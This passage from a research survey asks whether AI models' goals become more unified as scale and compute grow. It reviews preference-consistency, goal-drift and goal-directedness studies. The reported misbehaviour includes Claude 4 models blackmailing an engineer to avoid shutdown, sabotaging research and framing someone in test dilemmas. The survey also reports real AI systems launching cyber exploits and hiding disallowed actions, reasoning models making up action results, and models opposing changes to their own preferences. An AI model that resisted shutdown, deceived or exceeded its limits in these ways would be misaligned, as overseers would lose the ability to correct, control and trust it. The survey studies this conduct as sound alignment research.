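The first and third solutions look the same on this trip. They differ if someone in the bay offers to switch off the detector. A robot that still valued only speed there would accept, because its score would rise from −7 to −4. A robot with the combined goal would refuse, because its score would fall to −13. So planning can unify an agent's values, but only if the agent can foresee how they will change and has some control over the change. Even then, one value may override the other.

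### What more compute should change

Most of these theories don't mention specific amounts of compute, so their predictions have to be partly inferred.

| Theory | Planning as compute grows | Values as compute grows |
|---|---|---|
| Shard theory | More planning, in the service of existing values | Several values remain, though those that guide planning in many contexts gain influence |
| Ruthenis | A general planner appears and gradually takes control | They merge into one goal or a short list |
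| Hubinger and colleagues | More search if tasks are varied and the agent has enough time to run it | Coherent objectives, by assumption |
| Ngo | No specific prediction | They may become simpler and broader, but larger models have less need for this |

More planning would therefore be consistent with all four theories. To tell them apart, researchers would need to train agents of different sizes on the same varied tasks, give them different amounts of thinking time, and test whether larger agents or those with more time rank the same outcomes more consistently across contexts. They would also need to test whether an agent in one context tries to prevent or protect what it would value in another. The maze study did neither, since it examined networks of one size with no extra thinking time. However, researchers have begun to measure how consistent language models' preferences are at different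 scales.

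## Whether language models' goals become more unified with scale

A language model with one consolidated goal should rank outcomes the same way however the question is worded, act on that ranking, and stick to it through a long task. It should also do this without being told to. Each of these properties can occur without the others. A travel assistant might say it prefers trains to planes however the question is worded, yet still book flights. It might also search for the cheapest ticket through hundreds of steps because a user asked it to, with no preference of its own about price. Most studies measure only one of these properties, and scale does not affect them all in the same way.

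### Fitting a utility function to choices

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, measured stated preferences. They asked 23 models to choose between pairs of outcomes from a list of 500, which included receiving a kayak, a 10 percent fall in global poverty and an asteroid impact. The models could answer only "A" or "B". The researchers repeated the questions, swapped the order of the options, and looked for a utility function, which gives every outcome a number such that the model tends to choose the outcome with the higher one. Because answers vary, each outcome x has an average utility μ(x) and a spread σ(x), and the probability that the model chooses x over y is:

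P(x over y) = Φ( [μ(x) − μ(y)] / √(σ(x)² + σ(y)²) )

The function Φ turns the gap into a probability. A gap of 0 gives 50 percent, and a large positive gap gives nearly 100 percent.

Suppose a model chooses a horse over a kayak 76 percent of the time, and a kayak over a cloud storage account 76 percent of the time. Utilities of 1, 0.5 and 0 fit these choices if each outcome has a spread of 0.5. They also predict that the model will choose the horse over the storage account 92 percent of the time. If it does, one ranking explains all three choices. If it instead chooses the storage account over the horse 76 percent of the time, its preferences form a cycle, and no three utilities can reproduce them. With equal spreads, the best fit would give all three outcomes the same utility and predict 50 percent for every pair.

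The utility functions fit the preferences of more capable models better. In the largest models, fewer than 1 percent of sampled triples were cyclic (preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A), compared with the 25 percent expected from random choices. Larger models also valued gambles closer to the average utility of their possible outcomes, and probes could predict the utilities more accurately from these models' activations.

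This result is more about capability than size, because the models came from several families and the researchers mostly ordered them by score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. Higher-scoring models tend to be larger, but they also tend to have better data and more refined training. Better understanding may also explain part of the trend, since a model that barely understands what a carbon tax is can hardly rank it consistently. The more capable models also ranked outcomes more like one another, which Mazeika and colleagues attribute to overlapping training data. A consistent ranking could therefore be a good summary of widely held opinions.

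Some models always chose the same letter when the options were close. When asked to choose between $3,000 and a car, GPT-4o answered "A" whichever option was listed first. It chose $10,000 over the car in both orders, and the car over $1,000. Mazeika and colleagues interpreted the repeated "A" as expressing indifference, and counting such cases as 50–50 improved the fit for many models. It could equally be a default answer that models give when neither option stands out.

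They also tested GPT-4o and a smaller version in seven languages, with typing errors, with different wordings and labels, and with long software logs placed before the question. The rankings hardly changed, but none of these variations gave the model a different task while it was choosing.

### The same choice in a different task

Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) made that change in *LLMs Contain Multitudes*. They asked five models to compare 50 outcomes while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video blog script, or with no writing task. Each model could reason briefly in the style of the task before choosing.

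Models ranked outcomes in broadly the same order across contexts. The average correlation between rankings from different contexts was 0.96, where 1 means an identical order. Saving a life still ranked above receiving money, which ranked above owing it. Closer comparisons were less stable. On average, 61 percent of a model's outcomes changed rank significantly between at least two contexts, and the ratio of two outcomes' utilities typically differed by a factor of about 2.5 from one context to another. When writing a school essay, Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked preventing AI self-modification above preventing a death for six of seven world regions. It did so for two regions when writing a video script and for none in the other contexts.

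In a related experiment on preferences between countries, the researchers compared these effects with ordinary noise. For Llama-3.3-70B, changing the context produced significant differences in 37 percent of comparisons, while rewording the question did so in 10 percent. The lower rate for rewording fits the earlier finding that rankings remain stable when questions are reworded.

Trhlik and colleagues' measurements give only mixed support to their claim that the most capable model was the most sensitive to context and the smallest model the least.

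| Model | Significant changes in rank (%) | Average change in rank (places) | Typical change in exchange rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 12.0 | 2.7 | 1.69× |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 17.4 | 1.5 | 2.15× |
| Qwen3-30B | 29.4 | 3.0 | 2.33× |
| Mistral Small 4 | 17.6 | 2.9 | 2.49× |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 33.0 | 2.6 | 3.68× |

The larger Llama model's rankings moved less than the smaller one's, but more of the movements were significant, probably because its answers were less noisy. Exchange rates can also exaggerate small changes. If an outcome's utility rises from 0.1 to 0.2, every ratio involving it doubles or halves. The five models differ in developer and training as well as size, so the table can't isolate the effect of scale.

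These results are evidence against a unified goal, at least for close comparisons. A milder explanation is that a model helping with a Reddit post chooses what suits Reddit, as a human ghostwriter would. Trhlik and colleagues did not test whether the model's preferences changed or only its guess about what the user wanted. Smaller cues can also affect choices. In *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?* (2026), the average model was more than twice as likely to choose a premium product when a cue suggested pleasure as when it suggested practical use. People show similar effects.

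### Preferences that do not motivate

Stated preferences matter more if they guide what a model does. Mazeika and colleagues asked models open questions, such as which painting they would save from a burning museum. More capable models named their highest-utility option more often, and the largest did so more than 60 percent of the time. But these answers are still only statements, which a model can make without giving anything up.

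Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested whether seven models write better when the reward is an outcome they prefer. They first fitted utilities to each model's choices among outcomes such as saving lives in various countries or adopting certain policies. The utilities predicted 94.4 percent of choices left out of the fitting. The models then wrote essays, grant abstracts, reports on technical failures and translations for a supposed competition. If an entry won, a sponsor would fund an outcome from either the top or the bottom third of that model's own ranking. A panel of language models compared entries written for top-third and bottom-third outcomes without knowing which was which.

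| Difference between the prompts | Entries compared | Win rate (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome funded | Preferred outcome against dispreferred | 51.2 |
| Plea for effort | With the plea against without | 76.8 |
| Role | "World-class" writer against "skilled" | 61.2 |
| Harmful cause funded | Harmful cause against no cause | 40.5 |

The preferred outcomes made no detectable difference to the models' work. The models had room to improve, since a plea for effort made their work better, and they took the sponsor into account, since a harmful cause made their work worse. They therefore responded to a general cue for harm but not detectably to their own detailed rankings. This looks more like a contextual value heuristic than the pursuit of a high-utility outcome.

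Other comparisons of preferences and behaviour agree only in part. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models gave more weight to a partner's payoff and to the environment when asked directly about their preferences than when playing strategic games. *Value Leakage* (2026) reports that how long models persisted in a task that led to a donation depended on who would receive it. Values may therefore influence whether a model keeps going even if they don't improve its writing. None of these results shows how the link between preferences and behaviour changes with model size.

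### Consistent errors and scattered errors

If a model pursues the wrong goal, it should go wrong in the same way each time. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, used this idea to study actions instead of preferences. They gave models the same problem at least 30 times and divided the error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is the distance between the model's average answer and the right one, and variance measures how far its answers scatter around their average. Suppose the right answer is 10. A model that always answers 13 has a squared error of 9, all of it from bias. A model that answers 7 half the time and 13 the other half also has an average squared error of 9, but its average answer is correct, so all the error is variance. The researchers call variance's share of the total error "incoherence."

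A model's error-incoherence, the share of its error that comes from variance, can rise even as the model improves. If squared bias falls from 8 to 1 and variance from 2 to 1, total error falls from 10 to 2, but error-incoherence rises from 20 to 50 percent.

Hägele and colleagues tested the effect of size on general-knowledge questions, using Qwen3 models with up to 32 billion parameters. These models share a basic design, so comparing them is a better test of size than comparing models from different families. Bias and variance both fell as the models grew. Error-incoherence fell with size on easy questions. On the hardest questions it stayed level or rose, because bias fell faster than variance, though this trend was noisy.

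Longer reasoning went with more scattered errors in every model the researchers tested, including Claude Sonnet 4 and OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini. This is partly because models write more on harder problems, but the pattern also held within a single question. When the researchers split a model's attempts at each question into longer and shorter ones, the errors in the longer attempts were much more scattered, although about as many of those attempts were correct. The same was true of coding tasks in which the model took more actions than usual.

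More thinking may not itself make errors more incoherent, since a model that is unsure of its approach might both write more and reach a different answer each time. Raising the reasoning budget tests this more directly. Doing so improved accuracy and slightly reduced error-incoherence in every model except Sonnet 4.

Averaging several attempts helped more. With o4-mini, averaging E attempts divided the variance by about E and left the bias unchanged. For example, if squared bias is 2 and variance is 8, averaging four attempts cuts the variance to 2 and lowers error-incoherence from 80 to 50 percent. An agent can't average actions it has already taken, such as sending an email or deleting a file.

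These errors are weak evidence about a model's goals. A model that always names Sydney as the capital of Australia is consistently wrong but isn't pursuing a goal, and a model that answers a hard chemistry question differently each time may lack the knowledge to answer it. Hägele and colleagues reduced this second problem by letting the commercial models give a probability for each option, so that a model that lacked the answer could give the same probabilities each time instead of different guesses.

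They also trained small transformers of different sizes on a task with a known goal, which was to imitate a program that moves step by step toward the lowest point of a mathematical surface. Larger networks reduced bias much faster than variance, so they learned where to go sooner than they learned to get there reliably. A larger model could therefore be closer to the right goal on average while a larger share of its remaining failures looked aimless. The evidence about size is clear, but it comes from a simple artificial task with a single goal.

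### Sticking to a given goal

Failure can also come from lack of effort. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, define goal-directedness as a model's tendency to use the abilities it has toward the goal someone gives it:

goal-directedness = (actual result − random result) / (result with full use of abilities − random result)

One of their tasks was to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. The model could measure each block as often as it liked, but every measurement had a random error of about 10 percent. The researchers separately tested how accurately the model could estimate the height of a single block, then simulated how tall its towers would be if it estimated heights just as accurately while building. If random towers averaged 15 centimetres, the model's own towers 17 and the simulated ones 18, its goal-directedness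 would be (17 − 15) / (18 − 15), or about 0.67. A model that measures badly can still score 1 if its towers are as tall as the simulated ones.

Everitt and colleagues tested eight models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, and most scored below 1. All of them took fewer measurements when measuring was only the first step of a larger task. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably take more measurements, and then built a poor pair of towers. Telling a model to "really go for it" helped, but not enough to bring its score to 1.

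The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four main tasks, so goal-directedness seems to be a fairly stable property of a model. It was not closely related to ability. GPT-4o was excellent at building a specified arrangement of blocks but no better than other models when it had to choose the arrangement first. The test provides little evidence about scale or current systems, because the models date from 2025 or earlier and differ in training, and the researchers left out reasoning models, which often made up the results of their actions. The test also doesn't account for other goals that might compete with the task. For example, developers may have trained a model to keep its answers short, which would discourage repeated measurements.

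Distractions can also divert a model from its task. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* found that its agent coped well with variations of a task that didn't change its difficulty, but that irrelevant objects resembling a goal affected the agent's behaviour.

Goal drift is a gradual departure from the assigned goal during a long task. In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) studied it in a simulated investment fund. A model had instructions to maximise profit, but it also received news and stakeholder messages urging it to cut emissions instead. If the model had invested its whole budget, its drift was the share of the money in the wrong stocks for its assigned goal.

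Over 30 steps, GPT-4o-mini drifted from its goal of maximising profit, while the newer models hardly drifted. When newer models took over from GPT-4o-mini after it had drifted for 30 steps, Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash generally drifted further, even though the instructions still said to maximise profit. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently returned to the goal. Since GPT-5-mini is the smaller model of its family, size alone can't explain which models recovered.

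Models sometimes drifted even when they understood the goal. In another version, the fund had to cut emissions first and then switch to profit. After taking over from GPT-4o-mini, most models recognised the switch and put new money into profitable stocks, but they failed to sell the environmental stocks they had inherited, so part of the portfolio still served the old goal.

Extra thinking sometimes helped. When the researchers replaced the profit goal with the emissions goal partway through a run, Claude Sonnet 4.5 switched reliably with its thinking mode on but kept pursuing profit with it off. This comparison comes close to isolating the effect of test-time compute because it uses the same model. In the takeover after a planned switch, however, thinking gave Sonnet 4.5 no clear advantage. The failure to change goals also shows why persistence is an ambiguous measure, since the model persisted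 strongly in pursuing a goal that was no longer in its instructions.

Drift remained a practical problem in October 2026. *Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes it as hard to catch because it builds up through actions that each look reasonable. The paper trains a second agent to notice and correct it. Menon and colleagues found that the effect of an inherited history depended heavily on the setting, and their results differed in a simulated emergency room.

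### Values that training adds

In these tests a prompt supplied the goal. A model's own goal would have to come from training and influence the model without a prompt supplying it. One sign of such a goal would be an attempt to protect it. Mazeika and colleagues found that more capable models were more opposed to futures in which their own preferences had reversed, especially their strongest ones. This was again a stated preference, and the researchers say it does not show that the models resist such changes in practice.

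Training experiments can show how widely a model applies a value it has learned. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes Anthropic's work on a serious failure in its Claude 4 models. In fictional dilemmas, the models sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down, sabotaged research or framed someone for a crime. The table gives the average rate of such behaviour for Claude Sonnet 4 after different kinds of further training.

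| Further training | Misbehaviour (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 22 |
| Examples of an AI behaving well in similar dilemmas (30 million tokens) | 15 |
| Similar examples that also explain the AI's values | 3 |
| More examples of that kind (85 million tokens) | 1 |
| Advice to users who face a dilemma of their own (3 million tokens) | About 1 |

The last row is the most informative about how values carry over to new situations, because the model only gave advice in a chat during training but acted for itself, using tools, in the test. It did as well as a model trained on about 28 times as much material that closely resembled the test, and it also behaved better in a broader audit. The quality of the advice mattered a great deal. Without a final step in which Claude rewrote the advice to fit its constitution (Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act and why), the rate was 19 percent.

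Training on documents about the constitution, combined with stories about AIs behaving admirably, had a similar effect. In a separate experiment, it reduced the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 percent, although the stories were not about blackmail. The benefits of such training lasted through later reinforcement learning.

Training directly on the test dilemmas had narrower effects. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had this training, almost never blackmailed anyone in the test, but in very different situations it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which did not have it. In one dilemma, Sonnet 4 misbehaved more when the AI in the story was not called Claude. Kutasov and colleagues suggest that the model in that case treated the prompt as the start of a dramatic story and fell back on what it had learned from fiction about AIs. If so, its good behaviour depended partly on a cue that it was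 playing Claude.

Serious misbehaviour still occurs. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026), from the same company, reports that Claude and other AI systems have directed cyber exploits at real people and systems and tried to cover up disallowed actions. He says his team's current work is partly motivated by the need to anticipate how training will shape a model's alignment. Kutasov and colleagues' experiments can't show whether size would help, because they compared training data, not model sizes. A larger model might apply the same lesson more widely, or it might have more room to learn separate rules for different situations.

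Even wide carry-over would not prove that a model has a single goal. A model could avoid blackmail, sabotage and false accusations because it has one broad value, or because it has learned to recognise many kinds of ethical dilemma and respond to each with care. Its written reasoning may not show which. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, so researchers increasingly have to look in the model's activations for the values behind an action.
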